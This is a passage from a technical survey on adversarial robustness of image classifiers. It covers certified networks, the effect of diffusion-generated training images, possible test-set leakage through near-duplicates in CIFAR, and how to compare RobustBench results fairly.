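Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute this to robust overfitting, so certified networks seem to move from underfitting to overfitting as they grow. With generated images, the largest network was best at every budget. The images also helped more at larger budgets, raising the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255.

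Adding generated images matters more than the type of layer. Lai's group used generated images to train networks with seven ways of bounding L, and the networks' certified accuracies at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding the images to BRONet's training data raised its accuracy by 7.7 points.

On ImageNet, generated images raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7% at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt achieved similar accuracy without generated images but with many more parameters, reaching 40.3% with one billion and 41.2% with two billion.

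### Filtering and mixing

Hu and colleagues used a standard classifier to estimate how likely each generated image was to belong to its requested class, then removed the 20% with the lowest estimates. With equal numbers of original and generated images, this filter raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where generated images more often fail to match the requested class. The classifier had been pretrained on 940 million other images, so the filter used some information from outside the dataset. Altstidl's group chose its million images at random to avoid any influence from a classifier.

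After filtering, Hu and colleagues compared several mixtures at ℓ2 36/255.

| Original to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| original only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Hu and colleagues got their best results with a mixture of 75% generated images, close to the 70% that Altstidl's group found best in a preliminary test. Hu and colleagues tried nothing between 75% and 100%, so the optimum could be somewhat higher. In both studies, training only on generated images worked better than training only on the originals.

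### The highest certified accuracies

The table lists the highest deterministic results from these studies.

| Dataset | Budget | Certified accuracy | Network | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41.78% | SortNet | 10 million |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 55.2% | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes |
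| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 37.0% | Hu's extended LiResNet | yes |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no |

Smoothing did better at larger radii in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best smoothing method, which uses a diffusion model as a denoiser, certified 65.5% of images, compared with 52.2% for the extended LiResNet.

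At the usual ℓ∞ budget, SortNet's certified accuracy of 41.78% is 33 points below the 74.97% that Wu's vision transformer reached under AutoAttack. Some of this difference may arise because SortNet is more robust than its certificates guarantee. However, Huang and colleagues note that certified networks often also do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained networks, especially those trained on diffusion images.

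A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the original code for GloRo, the training method behind GloroNet and LiResNet. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, poses another risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Hu's extended LiResNet uses this method for its convolutions. LipNeXt does not, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its value of L depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

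## Checking generated images for similarity to the test set

A test set is meant to measure how well a classifier does on images it has not trained on. The largest generated set for CIFAR-10 in common use contains 50 million images, a thousand times as many as the original training set. Some may closely resemble test images, even though the generator never trained on the test set. If a classifier does well because it trained on near-copies of the test images, its robust accuracy does not reliably predict how it will handle other images.

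### How close matches arise

A generator that has learned what frogs look like will produce frogs in common poses on common backgrounds, and the test set also contains such frogs. As the generator produces more images, the closest match to each test image gets closer. If the images of a class vary in k independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of M random samples shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−1/k). With an illustrative k of 30, going from 50,000 to 50 million images reduces the distance by about a fifth. The same would happen with new photographs from the same source.

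Generated images can also closely match test images because of copying. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images, and some CIFAR-10 training images are near-duplicates of test images. A generator can therefore produce a near-copy of a test image that was not in its training data.

### The claim that similarity inflates scores

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that sampling on this scale gives classifiers an "Implicit Information Advantage", because they effectively train on near-duplicates of test images. They support this with three findings about similarity in feature space:

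- The generated sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training set is.
- The test images that benefit most from generated images are those with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

They conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate robustness on new images.

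Assessing the first finding requires comparing sets of equal size, because a much larger set will contain closer matches even if it comes from the same distribution. When Gowal and colleagues did this, DDPM images were spread over slightly fewer test images than real training images were, so this generator was not unusually prone to producing images close to the test set.

Ordinary learning would produce the second finding, because a training image helps most with images that resemble it, whether the training image is real or generated.

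A good generator should produce samples close to unseen images of the same kind, including the test images. If someone collected another 10,000 photographs in exactly the same way as the test set, the generator would have seen neither set. Its samples should therefore be about equally close to both, and a classifier trained on random samples should do about equally well on both. Similarity to the test set would inflate benchmark results only if the samples were closer to the test images than to other new images. The obvious way for this to happen is through duplicates shared by the training and test sets.

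### What the 1% result can show

The 1% result doesn't show that a random sample of generated images leaks test data, even though it looks like the strongest evidence of leakage, because the selection uses the test set. By the data-processing inequality, random samples from the generator add no information about the test images beyond what the training set provides. Picking the closest of a million samples to a particular test image can add up to log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits about that image. With a generated set of a million, 1% is 10,000 images, enough for every CIFAR-10 test image to have its own match.

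How surprising the result is also depends on the size of the full set. If the full set has 50 million images, 1% is 500,000. Wang and colleagues lost less than 2 points of robust accuracy when they used 500,000 generated images instead of 50 million, without using the test set to choose them. If the full set has a million images, 1% is 10,000, which would be too few to help much if chosen at random, so a comparable result would mean that the selection matters a great deal. Even then, the benefit might not depend on similarity to the test images in particular, since selection also helped when Ghosh's group chose images by clustering a classifier's features and when Sehwag and colleagues sorted images by their closeness to real ones in general.

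Splitting the test set in half would help to distinguish the two interpretations. Researchers would select the 1% of generated images closest to the test images in one half, train on them, and measure robust accuracy on both halves, then repeat the experiment with the halves swapped. If accuracy were clearly higher on the half used for selection, the selected images would be supplying something specific to those test images. If it were about equal, they would simply be good training images. The experiment would still provide little evidence about the full set of generated images, which nobody selected this way. To check the full set, researchers have to remove the near-copies or use new test images.

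### Duplicates within CIFAR

Leakage through duplicates is easier to establish because anyone can look at the pairs. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the CIFAR training images and used its features to find the nearest training image for each test image. An annotator then went through the pairs from closest to farthest and stopped after 20 in a row were clearly different. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot as the test image but differed in color, position or scale. Others showed different scenes that were hard to tell apart at first glance.

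| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of test images in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Share of the test set affected | 3.25% | 10% |
| Average rise in clean error after replacement | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

The last row compares the original test sets with ciFAIR, in which Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images. The ranking of six network designs barely changed between the two.

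The rise in error probably exaggerates the effect of memorization. A ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set. Replacing those images with new ones raised its error on the whole test set from 5.26% to 5.77%. That is 51 more errors on about 325 new images, so its error rate on them was around 16%, three times the rate on the rest of the test set. The replacements must be harder than average. With replacements of average difficulty, the error would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

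Barz and Denzler tested networks with standard training, but their count also sets an upper limit on how much these duplicates can explain in robust training. Wang's WRN-28-10 gained 10.2 points of robust accuracy from 50 million generated images. If the network trained without generated images got all 325 affected test images wrong under attack, and the network trained with generated images got them all right, the duplicates would account for 3.3 points of that gain. Their real contribution is almost certainly much smaller, because both networks trained on the same duplicates. The limit also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Benjamin Recht's group, which Barz and Denzler cite, counted duplicates as 8% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

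### Training images that diffusion models reproduce

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured copying directly. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and generated 65,536 images from each, about a million in total. They compared every generated image with the training images.

A fixed distance threshold did not work. Even with a very strict one, nearly all the apparent copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images at once. The group instead asked whether a generated image x̂ was unusually close to one training image x:

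$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\text{average of }\ell_2(\hat x,y)\text{ over the } n \text{ nearest training images } y}$$

They used α = 0.5 and n = 50. In one of their examples, a blue sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many others were about as close. Another image, which was a copy, was 0.07 from its nearest training image, while almost all others were more than 0.2 away. If the sky's 50 nearest neighbors average 0.07, its score is about 0.06/(0.5 × 0.07) = 1.7. If the copy's average at least 0.2, its score is at most about 0.07/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7, which is lower than the sky's even though its nearest match is further away.

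By this measure, the models reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the training set. The models copied almost the same set of images, according to *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), so switching to another generator may not avoid them.

These are copies of training images, which the classifier already has. A copy adds information about the test set only if the original image has a duplicate there. If copying were unrelated to duplication, we would expect about 7 of the 1,280 to have such a duplicate, since 286 duplicates among 50,000 training images is 0.6%. The true number could be higher because repeated images seem easier to copy. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had appeared at least 100 times in its training data, although the search had focused on repeated images.

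Training each model on half of CIFAR-10 probably also increased copying. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that memorization falls as the training set grows, and the generators used for robust training normally learn from all 50,000 images. But better generators reveal more about their training data. Nasr's group tested whether an attacker could tell which images a diffusion model had trained on. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of training images the attacker identified rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the model's FID improved.

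### An audit for a generated set

The sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images released by Wang's group are the natural ones to check first, since Huang and colleagues were still using them in 2026. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. **Measure distances against a baseline.** Train a standard classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images and use its features to find each test image's nearest generated image. Compare the distances with those to an equally large set of real training images. Then repeat the search for real photographs that are in neither CIFAR-10 set. If the generated images are closer to the test images than to these photographs, the test set may have a special advantage.
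2. **Find near-copies.** Rank the matches by the calibrated distance above, with the test image in place of x̂ and the generated images in place of the training images. Then inspect the closest pairs by eye.
3. **Remove the near-copies and retrain.** Also train a network after removing the same number of random images from the same classes, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.
4. **Test on new photographs.** Compare networks trained with and without generated images on both the original and the new test set.

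The number of images removed depends heavily on how step 2 defines a near-copy. Carmon's group removed about 13.5 million images when it applied its distance limit to Tiny Images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) used the same limit only to find candidates. It then removed a candidate if it was within a much smaller pixel distance of a test image, or if two measures of visual similarity, LPIPS and SSIM, both indicated a match. It removed 24,000 images as duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images. These thresholds are a useful starting point, but someone still has to look at the pairs, because Nasr and colleagues found that SSIM did not reliably identify copied CIFAR-10 images.

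A strict definition of a near-copy also matters for step 3. Removing the closest 1% of generated images would leave gaps in the training distribution around the test images, so robust accuracy could fall even without leakage, just as it could after removing the most relevant real photographs. A fall after removing only true near-copies would be much better evidence of leakage.

Instead of retraining, one can drop the matched test images and recalculate the score, which takes less compute. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) did this for classifiers pretrained on very large photo collections and found that near-duplicates barely affected the results. Those results were for clean accuracy, so the effect on robust accuracy needs to be checked separately.

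For step 4, the usual choice is CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues selected these images to match the original test set as closely as possible, but standard classifiers still lost 4% to 10% accuracy on them. The researchers thought overfitting to the old test set was an unlikely cause because newer, more accurate models lost less. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) instead suggests that small differences in how people labeled the images caused the drop. A lower score on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore normal and doesn't prove leakage.

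The more useful comparison is between gains. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a study of language models, defines an Inflation Score as the amount by which added data widens the gap between benchmark and held-out accuracy. Applied to robust accuracy, this becomes

$$\text{inflation} = \text{gain on CIFAR-10} - \text{gain on CIFAR-10.1}$$

where each gain is the difference between training with and without generated images. If a network gained 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-10.1, the inflation would be 4 points.

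Even an inflation of zero may not rule out a problem. For standard classifiers, each additional point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 went with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, so a gain that doesn't come from similarity to the test set could be larger on CIFAR-10.1. The relationship may differ for robust accuracy, so researchers would have to fit a line to robust networks trained without generated images. They could then check whether networks trained with generated images fall below it. CIFAR-10.1 is also small. At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error for one network is about 1.1 points, so an inflation of one point would be hard to detect.

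Existing measurements are fairly reassuring. In their RobustBench analysis, Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlates strongly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *OODRobustBench* that this analysis covered only 39 models and three changes of data. They evaluated 706 models under many more changes and found an almost perfect linear relationship between robustness on the original data and on the changed data, although robustness dropped severely when the data changed. Models that do better on the benchmark therefore usually do better on other data too. But a strong overall correlation could still hide a small, consistent shortfall among networks trained on generated images, which step 4 is designed to find.

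## Comparing results that used different data

Robust accuracies from two papers rarely differ for a single reason. The newer network was usually trained on more images, for longer, and with a different loss or architecture. Separating the effect of the data from that of the method requires finding two networks that differ as little as possible and checking what else changed between them.

### What RobustBench records

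RobustBench makes accuracies easy to compare because Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted network instead of relying on the submitter's figure. RobustBench documents training much less thoroughly. Its submission file has a single true-or-false field for additional data and no field for generated images, training length or compute.

Croce's group marks results that use outside data because such data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. Generated images also improve both, but the group counts networks trained on as many as 300 million of them as using no extra data. A short note under the paper's title gives the number of generated images.

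The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of April 2, 2026. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after training, and RaWRN is a redesigned WideResNet. The last column, which determines the ranking, gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

| Rank | Network | Marked as using extra data | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
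| 1 | WRN-94-16 | no | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | yes | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | no | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | no | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | no | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 11 | WRN-70-16 | yes | none | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 38 | WRN-34-20 | no | none | 86.10% | 58.09% | 58.09% |

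Every entry in the top ten either was trained on generated images or builds on a network that was. The highest entry that used neither generated images nor outside data is in 38th place, 15.6 points below the top. In late 2020, the top five entries on RobustBench all used outside data, and the best network without it was sixth, with 57.14%.

The extra-data mark is not always consistent. The MeanSparse entry is marked, although the network that MeanSparse modifies is not and the note mentions no outside images. The list also omits Wu's vision transformer, which reached 74.97%, and the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi's group trained to 60.07% without extra images. The 58.09% in the last row is therefore not the best result without extra data.

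### Four matched pairs

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with and without 500,000 photographs from Tiny Images. The table compares the resulting gain with three others. IKL is a revised Kullback–Leibler loss from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), and RaWRN comes from *Robust Principles* (2023).

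| What changed | Network | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 photographs added | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.73 |
| 100 million DDPM images added | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 66.10% | 8.96 |
| TRADES replaced by IKL, 20 million generated images in both | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.73% | 0.42 |
| WRN replaced by RaWRN, 50 million generated images in both | 70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

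**Photographs.** Both networks used the TRADES loss, weight averaging and the same activation function, and faced the same attacks. The run with photographs also used a different learning-rate schedule and, according to the group's default settings, batches of 1,024 images instead of 512. Both runs made about 19,500 updates, so the one with photographs processed twice as many images, but it used each original image about 120 times instead of 200.

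These differences probably explain little of the 8.73 points, because the group chose settings that suited each case. In a simpler comparison, it used plain adversarial training on twenty WRN-28-10 networks, ten with photographs and ten without. The networks averaged 58.41% with photographs and 50.80% without them, and the spread between runs was about a quarter of a point. The batch sizes also differed in this comparison.

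The gain was smaller in other settings. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 36.88%, and on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 it rose from 74.50% to 80.53%.

Both runs in the DDPM comparison used the same network, but the run without generated images lasted 200 epochs and the run with them lasted 2,000. The 8.96-point difference therefore reflects both the images and the longer training needed to make use of them.

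This comparison changes the loss but keeps the network architecture and the number of generated images fixed. According to Huang and colleagues, both runs lasted 2,400 epochs. However, different groups trained the two networks, so their settings may differ in smaller ways. Clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%.

The two networks differ in architecture, but both trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. They have the same number of layers and nominal width, but their internal design differs, so the compute may not be equal. The gain is 38 of the 10,000 test images, and it doesn't carry over to every kind of attack. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the table in Huang's paper shows a drop from 69.78% to 68.71%.

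The last two gains, 0.42 and 0.38 points, are close to what chance could produce. Wang and colleagues found a spread of 0.12 points across five repeated runs, which implies that two single runs would typically differ by about 0.17 points. Both gains are a little more than twice that. With the quarter-point spread that Gowal's group saw in 2020, two runs would typically differ by about 0.35 points, and neither gain would stand out.

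A method can look much more effective when its model is compared with one trained on less data. RaWRN-70-16 scores 13.93 points more than the WRN-70-16 trained without extra images, but only 0.38 points more than an ordinary WideResNet with the same amount of data and training.

### Same number of images, different data

Two papers can both use "500,000 images from Tiny Images" and still train on different images. Gowal's group repeated Carmon's selection procedure with another classifier and got a different set of the same size. With plain adversarial training, a WRN-28-10 trained with the new set reached 59.12% robust accuracy, compared with 58.41% with Carmon's.

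Using 30% labeled and 70% unlabeled images in each batch, instead of equal numbers, also added 0.95 points on Carmon's set. Both effects are larger than the gains from IKL and RaWRN. A comparison of two losses should therefore use the same image files, the same number of images, and the same ratio of labeled to unlabeled images in each batch.

### Same network, different attack

Even when two results use exactly the same data, a gain can come from the evaluation. MeanSparse changes an already trained network, so the original and modified versions share the same images, training length and most of the compute. It appears to raise the WRN-94-16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a larger gain than that from IKL or RaWRN.

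The apparent gain disappears under a stronger attack, which replaces the gradient of the added operation with an approximation that is easier to follow. This attack lowers the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, below the original's 73.71%. MeanSparse also appears to raise RaWRN-70-16's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack lowers it to 68.94%.

Figures in the column for the lowest known accuracy are also not always comparable, because not every network has faced the same additional attacks. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of April 3, 2026, RobustBench gives 39.18% for IKL and 38.77% for Wang's WRN-28-10, both with 50 million generated images. The figure for Wang's network comes from an attack called MALT, and the page reports no MALT result for IKL. Wang's network scores 38.83% under AutoAttack alone, so IKL's gain under the same attack is 0.35 points instead of 0.41.

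### Why the gains do not add up

The CutMix results from Rebuffi's group show why an improvement can't be split into a fixed number of points for data and a fixed number for method. All four networks below are WRN-70-16.

| | Padding and cropping | CutMix | Gain from CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 |
| 500,000 photographs | 65.88% | 66.56% | 0.68 |
| Gain from photographs | 8.71 | 6.49 | |

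Adding the photographs gives a gain of 8.71 points with ordinary cropping but only 6.49 with CutMix. Adding them and switching from cropping to CutMix therefore gives a combined gain of 9.39 points, less than the 11.61 points from adding up the separate gains. Because the gain from extra data depends on the training method, anyone reporting it needs to state which method they used.

Longer training can help or hurt depending on the data. In Wang's experiments, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs improved results with 20 million generated images but worsened them without those images. The better result therefore can't be attributed to the images or the extra epochs alone. The best way to report such a change is to test both training lengths with and without the generated images, which takes a lot of compute for a large network but is feasible for a smaller one.

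### Method gains usually shrink as data grows

Other methods besides CutMix also help less once a network has extra images. The next table compares the gains from several changes on CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from Huang's paper, the next four come from the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, and the last row combines their 2021 results with results from the leaderboard. MART is a loss that treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently, and SiLU is a smooth activation function.

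| Change | Gain without extra images | Gain with extra images | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKL | 1.88 | 0.44 | 20 million generated |
| Alignment with diffusion features | 2.44 | 0.55 | 20 million generated |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 | 500,000 photographs |
| MART instead of plain adversarial training | 1.13 | −0.16 | 500,000 photographs |
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | 1.11 | 1.04 | 500,000 photographs |
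| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.80 | 1.13 | 500,000 photographs |
| WRN-70-16 instead of ResNet-18 | 6.50 | 7.60 | 100 million generated |

(The IKL gain with generated images is 0.44 here and 0.42 above because Huang's table gives 67.75% for the network that RobustBench lists at 67.73%.)

IKL removed 4.2% of the baseline's errors under attack without generated images and 1.3% with 20 million of them. Alignment removed 5.5% and 1.7%. Because these figures are shares of the baseline's errors, having fewer errors left to correct doesn't fully explain the drop for either method.

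Huang and colleagues classify IKL as a method for reducing robust overfitting. Generated images already prevent most of that overfitting, so such a method has less left to reduce. The benefits of alignment may overlap with those of generated images for a different reason. On CIFAR-10, the target features for alignment came from the same diffusion model that produced the images, so the classifier could already learn some of that information from the images.

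The runs in Huang's table differ in network and training length as well as data. Those without generated images used a WRN-34-10 for 200 epochs, and those with 20 million used a WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs. The type of network clearly matters, since alignment added 1.27 points to a ViT-B/2 trained on the same 20 million images for 500 epochs. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, it added 0.72 points. On ImageNet, the gains from alignment and generated images were nearly additive for ConvNeXt-B, but for ViT-B/16, adding 4 million generated images reduced the gain from alignment from 1.33 points to 0.65.

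The gains from some methods do not shrink when extra images are added. In the 2020 experiments, the benefit of TRADES stayed about the same and the benefit of SiLU rose slightly, although differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Using a larger network helped at least as much with extra images as without them, which would make sense if small networks lack the capacity to use all the data.

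A new loss or regularizer that adds two points without extra images may therefore add less than half a point to a leading network. Testing it only without extra images would overstate its value for current practice. But it could still help people who lack the compute to generate millions of images or to train long enough to use them, and testing it only with those images could hide that benefit.

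### Outside data inside the generator

Generated images meaningfully count as "no extra data" only if the generator was trained solely on the benchmark's training set. Wang et al. tested generators that meet this condition and generators that don't on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, using WRN-28-10 for all the networks.

| Generator | Generator's training data | Share of original images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
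|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 100% | 400 | 21.56% |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 40% | 400 | 23.40% |
| DDPM-type model | ImageNet | 30% | 800 | 26.66% |
| EDM | ImageNet | 20% | 400 | 31.30% |

The two EDM rows are fairly well matched. They have the same network, number of generated images (one million), batch size and number of epochs, but differ in the share of original images. The generator trained on TinyImageNet added only 1.84 points, while the other added 9.74, so most of the larger gain depends on photographs from outside TinyImageNet, even though the classifier never trained on them directly.

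The DDPM-type model, from Gowal's group in 2021, is an older kind of generator than EDM, but its images gave 3.26 points more than those from the EDM trained only on TinyImageNet. The longer training may have contributed to this. Still, a reader who doesn't know what each generator was trained on could easily conclude that the older one is better.

Wang and colleagues disclose that their ImageNet generator used external data. A leaderboard that only marks external data as true or false can't show whether outside photographs were used to train the classifier directly or to train the generator. For a subset of ImageNet such as TinyImageNet, researchers should also check that the generator was not trained on the test images.

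Pretrained weights can also bring in outside data. Huang's best ConvNeXt-B started from DINOv3 weights, used both generated images and alignment, and reached 56.42% on ImageNet. A May 22, 2026 copy of the ImageNet list that Croce's group published with its software includes a ConvNeXt-B at 55.82% and a variant with a convolutional first stage at 56.14%. Huang's experiments show clear gains over their own baselines, which started from the same weights. The small lead over other groups' networks is much weaker evidence for the method, because the starting weights and training recipes differ.

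### What to report

Pan and colleagues worry about similarity to the test set and call for greater transparency in these benchmarks. Seven pieces of information would make most comparisons of data and method possible. The right-hand column lists them for Wang's WRN-70-16, which has 70.69% robust accuracy.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | class-conditional EDM |
| Generator's training data | the CIFAR-10 training set |
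| Number of different generated images | 50 million |
| Images seen in training, counting repeats | 100 million (20 million original, 80 million generated) |
| Training compute | about 2.1·10²⁰ FLOPs, by Bartoldson's rule |
| Source of the labels | the class requested from the generator |
| Result without extra images | 57.14%, from Gowal's 2020 paper |

The number of images seen is more useful than the number of epochs, because groups may define an epoch differently. The label entry should also name any classifier used to filter the images and the data used to train that classifier, since a filter pretrained on a large outside collection can also add information from that collection.

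The last entry in the example is the weakest because its baseline comes from another group and was trained for a tenth as long. A better baseline would use the same code and network, with the batch size, augmentation and stopping point tuned for training without extra images. Only removing the generated images from a 2,000-epoch recipe would cause robust overfitting and make them look more useful than they are. If the claimed gain is below about half a point, both the baseline and the new network need several runs with different random seeds.
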